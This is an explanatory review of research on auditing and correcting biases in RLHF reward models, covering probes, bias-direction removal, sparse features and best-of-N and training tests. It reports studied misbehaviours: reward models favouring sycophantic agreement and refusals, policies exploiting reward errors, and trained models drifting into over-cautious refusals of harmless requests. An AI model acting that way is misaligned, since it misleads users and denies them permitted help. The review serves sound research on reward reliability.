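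Marks and colleagues took activations from the five layers that training had changed most and compressed them with sparse autoencoders. They wrote triples of sentences such as "That movie was great", "That movie was okay" and "That movie was awful". As a measure of the feedback implicit in the network, they used the distance between the activations for the neutral word and those for the positive or negative word, with a minus sign for negative words. They trained a linear regression to predict this quantity from the activations and compared its predictions with the true VADER ratings.

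The probe's values matched the true ratings poorly. Marks and colleagues measured the match with Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two lists have the same order and 0 if their orders are unrelated. It was 0.023, 0.042 and 0.093 for the three models, and only the last was statistically significant. A tau of 0.093 means that the probe ordered about 55% of word pairs correctly. For one model, the probe gave "precious" a value of −0.81, against a true rating of 2.7. They suggest that a linear regression on five layers can't recover such fine distinctions, and that the models may not have learned the ratings of rare words. The probe's errors were indeed larger for words that the models seldom produced.

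The probes also reportedly gave the right sign for 76% to 82% of positive words and 84% to 92% of negative ones. These figures are hard to reconcile with the correlations, since ranking most positive words above most negative ones would alone produce a much higher tau.

The probes were at least 99.8% accurate on a coarser task, classifying activations as rewarded or penalised. Marks and colleagues used DPO to train four models on HH-RLHF, and trained the same four on a dataset that labels toxic replies as preferred. They had Llama 3 rewrite test conversations to be better or worse, then used logistic regression to classify the activations.

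That figure was the same for models trained in opposite directions. For the toxic task, the researchers swapped the labels, so the probe still had to separate the same two kinds of text. The result shows that the networks distinguish toxic from harmless text, which they probably did before any preference training, but not which kind a model had learned to favour.

In a smaller experiment, GPT-4 picked out internal features that seemed related to the sentiment task, and the researchers set those features to zero. Average reward fell from 1.95 to 1.69 in one model and from 2.07 to 1.96 in another, and stayed at 1.43 in the third. The effects are modest, but the experiment tested the models' behavior and not only what a probe can read.

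### Readable but unused

The near-perfect probes illustrate the main objection to this kind of evidence, which is that a probe can detect a property the network doesn't use. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) describes tests on synthetic data in which probes read a property from a network with high accuracy, even though the property was irrelevant to the task the network had learned. Fel and colleagues give the example of a reward model that detects when a response agrees with the user. Detecting agreement is harmless unless it raises the reward.

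A probe may have learned the task by itself, with little help from the network. Control tasks address this problem, but not the possibility that the probe found information in the network that doesn't affect the score.

Hewitt and Liang (2019) introduced control tasks in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, using probes that read parts of speech from ELMo, an early language model. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag, so "dog" might always count as a preposition. No network represents these tags, so a probe can learn them only by memorising which word has which. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. A linear probe scored 97.2% on real tags and 71.2% on random ones, for a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with a hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of only 4.5, so its slightly higher accuracy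 on real tags was weaker evidence that ELMo represents parts of speech.

The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still presents selectivity as a standard check and treats high selectivity as a sign that the network encodes the property. Low selectivity is harder to interpret. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that one method scored about 74% on random tags, although other tests suggested that the method itself learned little. The paper attributes the score to the network representing each word's identity, which makes random tags easier to learn too.

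A probe for harmlessness needs different controls, because the label applies to a whole response. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used two controls that can be adapted. Its probes might have succeeded just by detecting where in a chain of reasoning an activation came from, so one control gave every position a fixed random label and another shuffled the real labels within each position. For harmlessness, the topic of the prompt could take the place of position. If a probe does as well on labels assigned at random to each topic as it does on the real labels, it may only be recognising topics such as weapons or medicine.

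Testing the probe on topics absent from its training data is a more direct check. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in LLMs through Subconcept Probing* (2025) fitted linear probes for many subcategories of harm in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The probes averaged 90% on ordinary test data but 65% on data from a different distribution. The reason for looking inside the network was to support claims about responses that nobody has collected, and a harmlessness direction that stops working outside its training topics can't support those claims.

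Interventions address the second doubt, which is whether the network uses the information a probe can read. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) summarises one such intervention, amnesic probing, which Elazar and colleagues proposed in 2021. They repeatedly removed directions that let a linear classifier read a property, then measured how much the network's behaviour changed. As a control, they removed the same number of randomly chosen directions, since any damage to the activations may change behaviour. They found that how well a probe could read a property did not correlate with how much removing it changed the network's behaviour.

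Interventions also have limits. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* notes that, with one way of suppressing a property, a network that still does its task didn't need the information, but a drop in performance doesn't prove that the property was important. Removal can also be incomplete. Fel and colleagues trained an image classifier while erasing information about the background of bird photographs from a middle layer. Linear probes could then barely detect the background in that layer, but a nonlinear probe still could, and linear probes worked again within two layers. So if the reward doesn't change after an attribute is removed from an early layer, it may still depend on that attribute. This is less of a problem in the final layer, where the score is only a weighted sum.

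Researchers also cannot replace the intervention by studying how the score adds up. The final activations are the sum of what each layer's components add, so the reward splits exactly into one contribution per component. Nadaf calculated these contributions for a 2024 Skywork model and for ArmoRM on about 695 response pairs each. He then used activation patching, which copies one component's activations from one response into the computation for another and measures the change in the score. The two methods ranked the components differently, with a rank correlation of −0.256 for Skywork and −0.027 for ArmoRM. Later layers transform what earlier ones add and can compensate for its loss, so changing a component with a large contribution may make little difference to the score.

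### Removing biases from five reward models

In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) applied difference-of-means directions and projection to reward models that developers use. They studied three Skywork models from 2025, a model from the Allen Institute for AI (AllenAI), and a 2023 model based on the language model DeBERTa. They took all the directions from the final layer.

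For length, they had Llama-3.1-8B solve each school maths problem many times, and kept one correct and one incorrect solution per problem, of similar length (about 170 and 180 words). The same model then expanded the correct solution to an average of 477 words without changing the answer. They took the direction from the difference between the long and short correct solutions. The table shows how often each reward scored the correct solution above the incorrect one, before and after they removed that direction.

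| Reward model | Short correct solution | Long correct solution |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (2023) | 49.5% → 45.8% | 83.7% → 46.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% → 78.9% | 67.5% → 75.9% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% → 84.5% | 71.0% → 81.4% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% → 75.3% | 67.7% → 69.8% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% → 81.9% | 56.2% → 75.5% |

The older model did no better than chance when solutions were similar in length, and its 83.7% accuracy on long solutions came almost entirely from its preference for length. The four newer models favored short solutions instead. The AllenAI model's accuracy was 25 percentage points lower when the correct solution was long. Fein and colleagues think developers overcorrected when they curated training data to remove the preference for long answers.

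The 8-billion-parameter model that padded the solutions may also have made them worse, for example by adding repetition or mistakes, and a good reward should penalise that. The removal recovered most of the AllenAI model's lost accuracy without changing its accuracy on short solutions. This suggests that something the long rewrites had in common, rather than scattered mistakes, lowered the score, but it doesn't establish that length alone was responsible.

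The second bias was against hedging. Fein and colleagues put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of answers to questions from four datasets. When only the correct answer was hedged, accuracy fell by an average of 22.6 percentage points, and the drop ranged from 9 points for DeBERTa to 31 for the smallest Skywork model. After they removed a hedging direction, every model lost less than 2 points, and two did slightly better with hedged answers.

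A reward model should score a direct answer above a hedged one when it can identify the correct answer, and below it when it can't. Before the removal, Skywork-Llama-8B scored the direct version of a correct answer higher at least 87% of the time in every dataset, even on questions where it ranked an incorrect answer above the correct one. Afterwards, averaged over the four datasets, it did so about 65% of the time on questions it got right and 39% on those it got wrong. The model already contained information about its own reliability, but the bias against hedging had outweighed it.

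Position bias was harder to remove. All five reward models were more accurate when the correct option was in certain positions in a list. For DeBERTa on maths questions, the standard deviation of accuracy across the four positions fell from 27.7 points to 4.3. For the smallest Skywork model, it fell only from 17.2 to 16.0, a change within the margin of error.

### Whether the removals were precise

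These corrections had little effect on accuracy elsewhere. Removing the length direction lowered average accuracy on RewardBench 2 from 70.1% to 69.3%, and removing the hedging direction left it at 70.1%. Where removing the hedging direction changed which response a reward model preferred, GPT-5.1 rated the newly preferred response as more uncertain than the previous one (3.3 out of 10 against 2.4), so the direction still tracked uncertainty on different text. The length correction also worked in best-of-N selection.

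Accuracy can stay nearly the same while the reward changes a great deal. When Fein and colleagues removed the hedging direction from one Skywork model, its accuracy on RewardBench 2 moved by only 0.1 points, but the average lead of good responses over bad ones shrank from 20.2 to 5.2 points. Hedging can hardly account for three quarters of that lead, so the direction must also carry much of what the reward uses to judge quality in general, and what remained happened to rank responses in much the same order. Researchers name a direction for how they made it, so it can contain more than its name suggests. The smaller lead would matter in RLHF, which weighs the reward against a penalty for moving away from the starting model.

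Projection did not fix two other problems, which Fein and colleagues call high-complexity biases. One was sycophancy, meaning agreement with an answer the user suggests. On questions where a reward model had ranked the correct answer first, a wrong suggestion from the user led it to favour the wrong answer 24% to 63% of the time. Removing a direction for agreement reduced this in many cases, but it also made the models less responsive to correct suggestions. On one set of questions, the rate at which wrong suggestions swayed Skywork-Qwen-8B fell from 36.5% to 16.0%. Among questions it would otherwise have got wrong, the share on which correct suggestions helped fell from 57.0% to 16.8%.

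Fein and colleagues take this as evidence that sycophancy is too entangled with useful signals for a linear correction. The example also fits a simpler explanation, in which agreement with the user may be a linear direction and removing it makes the reward ignore the user, whether the user is right or wrong. The researchers wanted to remove only agreement with mistaken users, and for that the reward would have to depend on whether the user is right. Their probes could barely distinguish agreement with right users from agreement with wrong ones, which supports this explanation. But it doesn't fit the result on maths questions, where the removal made the AllenAI model favour wrong suggestions more often, 88.7% of the time instead of 75.6%.

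The other problem was sensitivity to the style of particular language models. Fein and colleagues measured how probable each response was under one language model compared with a panel of others, and correlated this with the reward. The correlations averaged about 0.1 in absolute value, but all five rewards tended to be higher for text that was relatively probable under Qwen2.5-7B, with correlations of 0.18 to 0.37. Qwen-like text might be better, so this is weaker evidence of a fault than the controlled edits.

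To support the division into simple and complex biases, they measured the AUC of a linear classifier separating each pair of classes, before and after removing one direction. For length, AUC fell from 0.84–1.00 to 0.51–0.77. For style, it fell from 0.66–0.85 to 0.53–0.62. By this measure, one direction captured style at least as completely as length, so the case for treating style as a different kind of bias is weak.

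### Editing sparse features instead

Since one direction can carry several things at once, some researchers first use a sparse autoencoder to split the activations into many narrower features. In *SteerRM*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) used this method on formatting. They generated 500 pairs of responses with the same words, one with Markdown and one without, and looked for features that were consistently more active with Markdown. One of these features responds to the double asterisks that mark bold text. They set the top ten features to zero whenever the reward model scored a response.

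On RM-Bench, this raised accuracy on hard comparisons, where the wrong answer has the more elaborate style, by an average of 7.3 points across six reward models. Accuracy on easy comparisons fell by 5.1 points, as expected if the models had been using formatting as a shortcut. Where the styles matched, it fell by 1.0 point. A Skywork model still kept much of its reliance on style, since the gap between its accuracy on easy and hard comparisons shrank only from 42 points to 27.

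Sun and colleagues conclude that this kind of correction requires splitting activations into sparse features. Their comparison experiment is good evidence against subtracting a fixed amount from every response, but not against using directions in general. They subtracted the average difference between Markdown and plain activations at each layer, even for responses with no Markdown, and overall accuracy fell to between 48% and 60%. For the Skywork model, the subtraction reversed the bias, with 20.8% accuracy on easy comparisons and 81.5% on hard ones. Projection removes only as much of the direction as each response contains, and Fein and colleagues' results show that it can work without a sparse autoencoder.

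*SparseRM* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) builds a new reward from such features instead of correcting an old one. It chooses 128 features that are active more often in preferred responses and 128 that are active more often in rejected ones, then trains a small network to score a response from its values along the 256 corresponding directions. With about 1,000 labelled examples per task, it outperformed most conventional reward models on tests of truthfulness and safety. Anyone can list the inputs to the reward, which makes it easier to audit. However, the method selects features only by their association with preferred or rejected responses, so it will pick up a feature for apologies as readily as one for harmlessness.

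### Neurons for helpfulness and harmlessness

Most of this work looks for correlates of the intended attributes, but Tanwar and Atanasova looked for the attributes themselves. They trained small reward models on the helpful part of HH-RLHF, the harmless part, or both. In each model, they ranked the neurons by average activation on the kind of data it was trained on, called the top 10% its objective-specific neurons, and set them to zero.

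In the harmless-only models, accuracy fell by an average of 12 points on safety tasks and rose slightly on helpfulness tasks. In the helpful-only models, accuracy fell by 7 points on helpfulness tasks and rose by about 5 on safety tasks. Tanwar and Atanasova conclude that each set of neurons promotes its own objective and suppresses the other.

Results on individual tasks suggest a less specific effect. Without these neurons, the harmless-only models scored the refusal higher on 71.2% of unsafe XSTest prompts, down from 98.7%, and on 67.2% of safe ones, down from 94.2%. The gap between unsafe and safe prompts changed little, from 4.5 points to 4.0, so the neurons supported a preference for refusals but had almost no role in distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones.

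These neurons may not specifically represent even the preference for refusals. On nearly every task, accuracy moved towards chance, whether it had started above or below. General damage to the network would have the same effect. Tanwar and Atanasova found that removing random neurons had less effect, but they had selected their own neurons for high average activation. Setting a highly active neuron to zero disturbs the network more than doing so to a less active one, so random neurons with similar activation would be a fairer control.

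They also asked why training on both parts produced worse specialists. The helpful-only and harmless-only models shared about 50% of their combined objective-specific neurons, against 30% for random selections with the same number per layer. Setting the shared neurons to zero in the models trained on both parts reduced accuracy by 10.0 points on safety tasks and 4.4 on helpfulness tasks. Setting the unshared neurons for either objective to zero reduced accuracy by at most 1.2 points. Some of this difference arises because more neurons were set to zero in the first case. When two sets of equal size share 50% of their combined neurons, there are twice as many shared neurons as unshared neurons for either objective.

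Finally, Tanwar and Atanasova patched activations from the two single-objective models into the model trained on both parts. If the shared neurons represented something useful to both objectives, the two patches should have changed accuracy in the same direction. They scored each task +1 if this happened, −1 if the changes were opposite and 0 if there was no effect. On safety tasks, the shared neurons averaged −0.50, compared with 0.38 for random neurons. On helpfulness tasks, the averages were hardly different, at −0.04 and 0.09. This is some evidence that the objectives compete for the same neurons, but it comes from eight kinds of safety task, most of which reward either refusing or answering. Patches from two models with opposite preferences about refusal would change accuracy on those tasks in opposite directions, even if neither model represented harm.

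A sharper test would fit separate directions for harmful content and refusal wording, using the four-version design to vary each while holding the other fixed. In the final layer, multiplying each average difference by u would only reproduce the treatment effects already measured from the scores. If harmful content has no effect on the score, probes would help show why. If a probe can detect it on new topics, the network has the information, and better comparisons might train the reward to use it. If no probe can detect it, those comparisons may only strengthen the preference for refusals.

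## Judging the reward by what optimising it produces

A reward's mistakes can be rare in an audit and still become common in the optimised model, because optimisation favours high-scoring responses. Suppose one in every 1,000 of a model's responses contains an odd phrase that the reward overrates by 5 points, and all other responses score the same. An audit of 500 responses has a 61% chance of missing the phrase entirely. Best-of-64 sampling returns a response with the phrase for 6% of prompts, and best-of-1,024 does so for 64%. Penalised optimisation multiplies the probability of each response by exp(r/β) and rescales, so the phrase appears in 13% of responses if β is 1 and in 96% if β is 0.5.

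*How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (2026) describes this as a weighting problem. Developers fit the reward to ordinary responses, but its errors matter most on the responses that optimisation makes common (the policy-induced distribution). A developer who only reads the scores may never notice a small error on those responses. *Unlocking the Critic* (2026) describes such a bias as "harmless to read and unsafe to optimize against".

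That work turned the score of a critic, a network that predicts how well a response will do, into a reward for maths problems. The raw score fell as responses got longer. A correction changed its correlation with length from −0.58 to −0.26 among correct responses and from −0.32 to +0.22 among incorrect ones. Models trained on such scores exploited any remaining dependence on length, and their responses grew or shrank depending on the strength of the correction.

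### Best-of-N and penalised training as tests

Best-of-N takes less compute, because the tester doesn't have to train anything and can reuse the same candidates for every reward under test. The tester compares the responses that the reward picks from N candidates with an ordinary sample from the starting model. This optimises the reward only mildly, because selection can make a response at most N times as common and can't produce one that the starting model never writes.

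Training has no such limit. In group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common method, the model writes several responses to each prompt, and training makes those that score above the group's average more probable. After hundreds of steps, the model may write in ways it almost never did before. Malik and colleagues note that testers can measure the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the starting model for both best-of-N and training, so they can compare the two at the same divergence.

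The two tests can give different results for the same reward. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that a reward that ranks every response correctly is always optimal for best-of-N but can produce a worse model in RLHF than a less accurate reward. Best-of-N uses only the order of the scores, while training also uses the size of the gaps between them. A poor result from training is therefore weaker evidence that the reward ranks responses wrongly than a poor result from best-of-N.

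Either test needs a controlled comparison. *EnGRICH* (2026) is a good example. It compared four training runs that had the same prompts, starting model, settings and generation budget, and differed only in the frozen reward model. Evaluators independent of those reward models assessed the finished models.

Testers also have to decide what to record before and after optimisation. For a harmlessness reward, they would want independent harm labels on responses to dangerous requests. A reward that favoured refusal wording would also reduce harm on those requests, so they should record how often the model refuses safe requests or fails to answer, as well as response length, stated confidence and agreement with the user.

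### Five outcomes of correcting a bias

The most developed argument for outcome tests concerns corrected rewards. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) ask what happens when a developer finds that a reward depends on a correlate, such as length, and removes that dependence. They compare two models trained from the same starting model with the same β, one optimised against the original reward and the other against the corrected one. The outcome depends on the change in the true reward, meaning what the developers want, and the change in the average of every other correlate.

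| Change in true reward | Other correlates stay the same | Another correlate changes |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Success | Contaminated success |
| Stays the same | No effect | Substitution (neutral) |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Substitution (harmful) |

In a contaminated success, the correction improves the model overall but also shifts another correlate, which a developer who looks only at the improvement will miss. Overcorrection can happen because the correction is too strong or because the correlate carries real information about quality, as length does when a question needs a detailed answer. To tell these causes apart, Lamparth and colleagues suggest applying the correction at partial strength. If the half-corrected reward beats the original, the full correction was too strong. If no partial correction does, weakening the correction won't help.

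### A two-feature example

Removing one bias can make another worse. Suppose a reward gives one point for each unit of length and one for each unit of confidence, and the developers care about neither. Across the starting model's responses, both attributes have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. Their correlation is −0.5, because longer responses tend to hedge more.

If the attributes follow a normal distribution, penalised optimisation leaves their variances and correlation alone and moves their averages by

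shift = Σc / β

where Σ is the table of variances and covariances and c lists the reward's weights. With β = 1, the original reward has c = (1, 1) and produces these shifts:

- length: 1 × 1 + (−0.5) × 1 = 0.5
- confidence: (−0.5) × 1 + 1 × 1 = 0.5

The developer now removes the weight on length, so c = (0, 1):

- length: 1 × 0 + (−0.5) × 1 = −0.5
- confidence: (−0.5) × 0 + 1 × 1 = 1

After the correction, responses become shorter than the starting model's, and confidence rises twice as much as it did before, even though the reward's weight on confidence is 1 in both cases. Before the correction, the reward for length limited the rise in confidence, because making responses longer also made them more hedged.

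The result depends on the starting model. The table repeats the calculation for two others, with the same original and corrected rewards.

| Correlation of length and confidence | Shifts under original reward (length, confidence) | Shifts under corrected reward (length, confidence) |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | −0.5, 1.0 |
| 0 | 1.0, 1.0 | 0, 1.0 |
| +0.5 | 1.5, 1.5 | 0.5, 1.0 |

The same correction makes confidence rise further in the first case, has no effect on it in the second, and makes it rise less in the third. Predicting which will happen requires knowing something about the starting model as well as the reward.

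### Why an audit cannot certify a correction

The main theorem of Lamparth and colleagues generalises this observation. No score computed from an audit distribution can always distinguish success, contaminated success, substitution and overcorrection, even if the tester knows the original reward, the corrected reward, the attributes and the true reward of each response. This limit applies to ranking accuracy, win rates, calibration, correlations with length and any combination of them.

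The proof constructs four situations in which each response has three attributes, which can be called length, confidence and quality. The true reward is quality alone, the original reward is the sum of all three, and the correction removes length. All four situations use the same audit responses, so they have the same audit scores. The situations differ only in how the attributes correlate in the starting model. With β = 1, the correction changes confidence by minus the correlation between length and confidence, and changes the true reward by minus the correlation between length and quality.

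| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with quality | Change in confidence | Change in true reward | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | Contaminated success |
| 0.5 | small and positive | −0.5 | slightly negative | Substitution |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

The construction is valid, but the word "substitution" overstates what happens in it. Confidence falls in both cases where it changes, and the definition counts either a fall or a rise as redirection. A correlation of −0.5 between length and confidence would fix this by making confidence rise, and the rest of the proof would still hold. More importantly, true reward falls because length went with quality in the starting model's responses, and the change in confidence contributes nothing to that loss. So the theorem shows that an audit can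 fail to detect substitution, but not that substitution causes harm.

The definition also makes a clean success very rare, because correcting length in this setting shifts confidence whenever the two are correlated at all. Natural attributes are nearly always correlated to some degree, so the practical questions are how large the shift is and whether it matters.

The proof depends on an audit set that doesn't come from the starting model. Lamparth and colleagues point out that if the audit responses are sampled from that model and β is known, testers can weight each response by exp(r/β) and estimate the outcome without training anything. This works only for gentle optimisation. In the two-feature example with a correlation of −0.5, 10,000 weighted samples under the original reward are equivalent to about 3,700 ordinary ones when β is 1, about 180 when it is 0.5, and about one when it is a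 third.

Even when the starting model is fixed, ranking accuracy has a second limit, which is that it doesn't measure the scale of the scores. Multiplying every score by the same positive number leaves all rankings unchanged but changes the optimised model, since halving the scores has the same effect as doubling β. This matters for corrections like Fein and colleagues' removal of a hedging direction, which shrank one model's score gaps but barely changed its accuracy. Lamparth and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the spread of the scores before and after any correction.

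The choice of audit set can also change the correction. In another of their constructed examples, the reward includes a term for the square of length, so its slope with respect to length depends on how long the audit responses are. Moving the average audit length from 0 to −1.5 changed the estimated weight on length from 1.0 to −1.4. With everything else fixed, including the starting model, the outcome changed from harmful substitution to contaminated success.

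### What evidence would be enough

A companion theorem states that samples from both optimised models are enough to identify the outcome, provided that the tester also knows the true reward and has a list of the correlates. This follows almost immediately from the definitions, since the outcomes are defined by averages over those samples. Its value lies in the procedure it supports:

1. Optimise the same starting model against the original reward and against the corrected one, by best-of-N or a short training run.
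2. Measure the intended attribute with a judge that doesn't share the reward's specification.
3. Measure the corrected attribute and the others that might have moved, including at least length, confidence and sycophancy.
4. Repeat the comparison with a starting model from a different family.

Measurements are noisy, so testers need a margin within which they treat a change as zero. Lamparth and colleagues suggest basing this margin on the standard error and counting any correlate that changes by more than its margin as a redirection. They accept that this produces false alarms. With ten independent correlates and a 95% margin for each, a correction that moved none of them would still appear to move at least one 40% of the time.

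### A length penalty in training

Lamparth and colleagues tested for substitution in a training run. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO for 600 steps on general requests, using an 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model. They subtracted a penalty of λ points per 100 tokens from each score. They set λ to 0, 4 or 8 and ran each setting with four random seeds.

They then tested the models on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge exam, and TriviaQA, a set of factual questions with free-form answers. For TriviaQA, the models also output an estimate of how likely each answer was to be correct.

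| | Before training | No penalty | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| MMLU accuracy | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separates right from wrong answers (AUC) | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |

The strongest penalty shortened responses by 17%, as intended, and left MMLU accuracy unchanged. But TriviaQA accuracy fell by 15 points, and the models became slightly more confident. Training without the penalty caused neither change, so the penalty was responsible. Sycophancy, measured by how often a model changed its answer when the user questioned it, did not change significantly.

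The researchers classify this as harmful substitution, in which pressure moved from length to confidence. Their explanation is plausible, since other studies have found that reward models prefer confident answers and that language models write more when they are unsure. A penalty on length may well therefore discourage hedging. The researchers also found a link between length and endorsement. In 14,375 replies to people whom users of a Reddit forum had judged to be in the wrong, replies that endorsed the person were about 125 characters shorter than the rest. When the models gave a separate one-word verdict instead, siding with the person was not reliably associated with the length of the reply.

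The figures fit a simpler explanation about as well, which is that the penalty damaged the models' ability to recall facts and barely changed their confidence. The gap between confidence and accuracy grew from 0.24 to 0.43, and four fifths of that growth came from falling accuracy. Lamparth and colleagues didn't test whether the reward came to depend more on confidence in the trained models' responses, and they didn't count refusals, which would also lower accuracy. The size of the damage is also uncertain, since the 95% interval for accuracy at λ = 8 runs from 0.29 to 0.52.

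Whether the correction counts as harmful also depends on which measure stands in for the true reward. It was harmful as measured by TriviaQA but not by MMLU, and neither test measures the quality of responses to the general requests used in training. The experiment does show that a correction can achieve its stated aim and still make a model worse in a way that a developer tracking only length and MMLU would miss.

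Other training runs point to refusal, a correlate closer to harmlessness. Lamparth and colleagues cite earlier work in which models trained with the same kind of length penalty, but a different reward model, drifted towards over-cautious refusals late in training. That work gave examples of the drift but did not compare its size with any drift in training without the penalty.

### Re-testing two published corrections

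The same researchers used best-of-64 to re-test two published corrections for length. Fein and colleagues' projection removes a length direction from the final activations. Huang and colleagues' 2025 method fits a smooth curve of reward against length and subtracts it from the scores. The researchers sampled 64 responses from Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct for each of 512 general instructions and 807 school maths problems, then selected the response that each of five reward models scored highest, with and without each correction.

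The curve method succeeded by the usual measure. Across all responses to the general instructions, the average size of the correlation between reward and length fell from 0.316 to 0.037. But best-of-N compares only responses to the same prompt, and within each prompt the average size of the correlation rose slightly, from 0.103 to 0.116.

Suppose requests for essays get long answers with high scores, requests for a capital city get short answers with low scores, and the reward does not depend on length among answers to the same request. Length and reward are then strongly correlated in the pooled data. Subtracting this length trend from the reward creates a preference for the shorter answer to each request.

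In the table, a win rate above 50% means that, after adjustment for length, a language-model judge preferred the corrected reward's choices to the original reward's.

| Reward model | Correlation within prompts: original | After projection | After curve method | Win rate: projection | Win rate: curve method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (2023) | 0.168 | 0.005 | 0.048 | 54.4% | 50.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | −0.061 | −0.011 | −0.099 | 46.2% | 48.7% |
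| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.134 | 0.087 | −0.065 | 51.5% | 50.1% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.065 | 0.032 | −0.138 | 51.7% | 48.2% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 0.088 | 0.041 | −0.228 | 51.8% | 51.2% |

The curve method made responses significantly worse for two reward models and better for two. The projection made them better for four and worse for the AllenAI model. On the maths problems, average accuracy was 62.1% with the original rewards, 62.8% with the projection and 61.2% with the curve method. The curve method lowered the AllenAI model's accuracy from 71.5% to 67.9%.

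These results support checking a correction by its outcome, because the dependence on length within prompts doesn't predict the win rate either. The projection brought the AllenAI model's correlation with length close to zero but produced the worst win rate in the table. The curve method gave the smallest Skywork model the strongest preference for short responses, but that model's win rate rose. However, testers could have found the fault in the curve method without optimising anything, by computing the correlation within each prompt on the 64 samples.

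The comparison between the two methods calls for some caution because Lamparth and Fein also developed the projection, and they ran the curve method at only one strength for every reward model. Huang and colleagues had reported that a stronger setting worked better on RewardBench. They also found that training on curve-corrected rewards raised length-adjusted win rates by about 7 to 9.5 points. The only attribute the re-tests recorded was length, so they can't distinguish substitution from overcorrection.

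### A survey of 30 corrections

Lamparth and colleagues then examined 30 published works on correcting biases in preference learning. None reported enough evidence to establish a clean success. In five, the true reward fell in at least one setting, although for two of those the only evidence came from the best-of-64 re-tests. Another twelve reported that the optimised models improved, but didn't measure enough other attributes to rule out substitution. The remaining thirteen didn't isolate or measure the correction's effect on the optimised model's quality.

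This finding is about what researchers measured, and many of the corrections may well have worked. No work in the survey tracked confidence in the optimised models, and few tracked anything except length. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, one of the few, found that refusals of harmless requests under best-of-N were 0.1 to 0.7 percentage points more common with the corrected reward than with the original at every N. A shift that small would count as redirection if it exceeded the noise, but most developers would probably accept it in exchange for a better model.

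### How much audits still reveal

The theorem is about certifying that a correction worked. An audit can't guarantee that a repaired reward will produce a better model from every starting point, but it can find a fault. Tanwar and Atanasova's harmless-only models scored refusals higher on 94% of safe prompts, and a developer who measures this knows about the preference without optimising anything.

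Audits also partly predict outcomes. Lamparth and colleagues cite a study that trained ten reward models with increasing amounts of label noise and optimised a model against each. The rank correlation between RewardBench accuracy and the quality of the result was 0.75 for best-of-N and 0.61 for reinforcement learning. An audit is therefore a useful first filter, especially when the rewards differ a lot in quality.

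The prediction can fail when the audit prompts differ from the training prompts. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) compared several measures of accuracy with how much training improved a model, using another reward model as the ground truth. Accuracy on RewardBench 2 correlated negatively with the improvement, while accuracy on the training prompts was considerably more predictive. Part of the gap between audit results and training outcomes therefore comes from poorly matched prompts, which testers can fix without optimising anything.

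### The limits of outcome tests

*Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) gives two reasons for avoiding tests that train a policy. Training takes a lot of computation, and it tests the reward only on the behaviour it ranks highest, whereas comparing rankings covers both good and bad behaviour. The computation is a serious obstacle in the paper's setting, simulated environments with long tasks, but is more manageable for language models. Lamparth and colleagues ran each of their experiments on a single graphics processor or through a commercial interface, though with models of only 1 to 3 billion parameters. A developer of a much larger model might have enough computing power to run best-of-N for every candidate reward but full training for only a few.

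The objection about coverage is harder to answer. A reward may select good responses from one model and still misjudge responses that this model rarely writes. If the developer later replaces the starting model, those responses may become common. The proof of the theorem relies on this dependence on the starting model. The same dependence limits outcome tests, since a good result with one starting model doesn't guarantee a good result with another. Testing two models from different families reduces the risk but doesn't remove it. Similarly, a good result at one penalty strength or training length may not hold at another.

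An outcome test also needs a judge, who, like labellers, may share the reward's biases. Adjusting for known biases helps only partly. Lamparth and colleagues mention a model whose length-adjusted win rate ranged from 23% to 29% when only the requested answer length changed.

The test covers only the attributes that someone recorded. Lamparth and colleagues advise researchers to claim "no substitution within the measured panel", since optimisation pressure may have moved to an attribute outside it. For a harmlessness reward, a panel that included length, confidence and sycophancy but not refusals would miss the correlate that HH-RLHF seems most likely to teach. Researchers need other evidence to choose the panel, such as the comparisons themselves and edited pairs.

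## Whether the tests carry over to implicit rewards

Most of the evidence so far comes from explicit reward models, but developers who use DPO have only an implicit reward. Some of them also use that reward to make training data. For example, *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) uses it to rank a model's own responses for another round of DPO.

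In theory, explicit and implicit rewards trained on the same comparisons would agree, given enough data and a flexible enough network. If that held in practice, a developer could audit an explicit reward model and apply the results to a DPO model trained on the same data.

### Scoring a response token by token

A language model's probability for a response is the product of its probabilities for each token, given the prompt and the tokens before it. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so the implicit reward is

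r_implicit(x, y) = β Σₜ ln[π(yₜ | x, y₍₍ₜ₎₎) / π_ref(yₜ | x, y₍₍ₜ₎₎)]

where yₜ is the token at position t and y₍₍ₜ₎₎ stands for the tokens before it. The tester runs the finished response through both the trained model and the starting model and records the probabilities. Suppose a user asks how to get past a jammed lock, and the response is "Please call a locksmith."

| Token (invented figures) | Starting model | Trained model | Log-ratio |
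|---|---|---|---|
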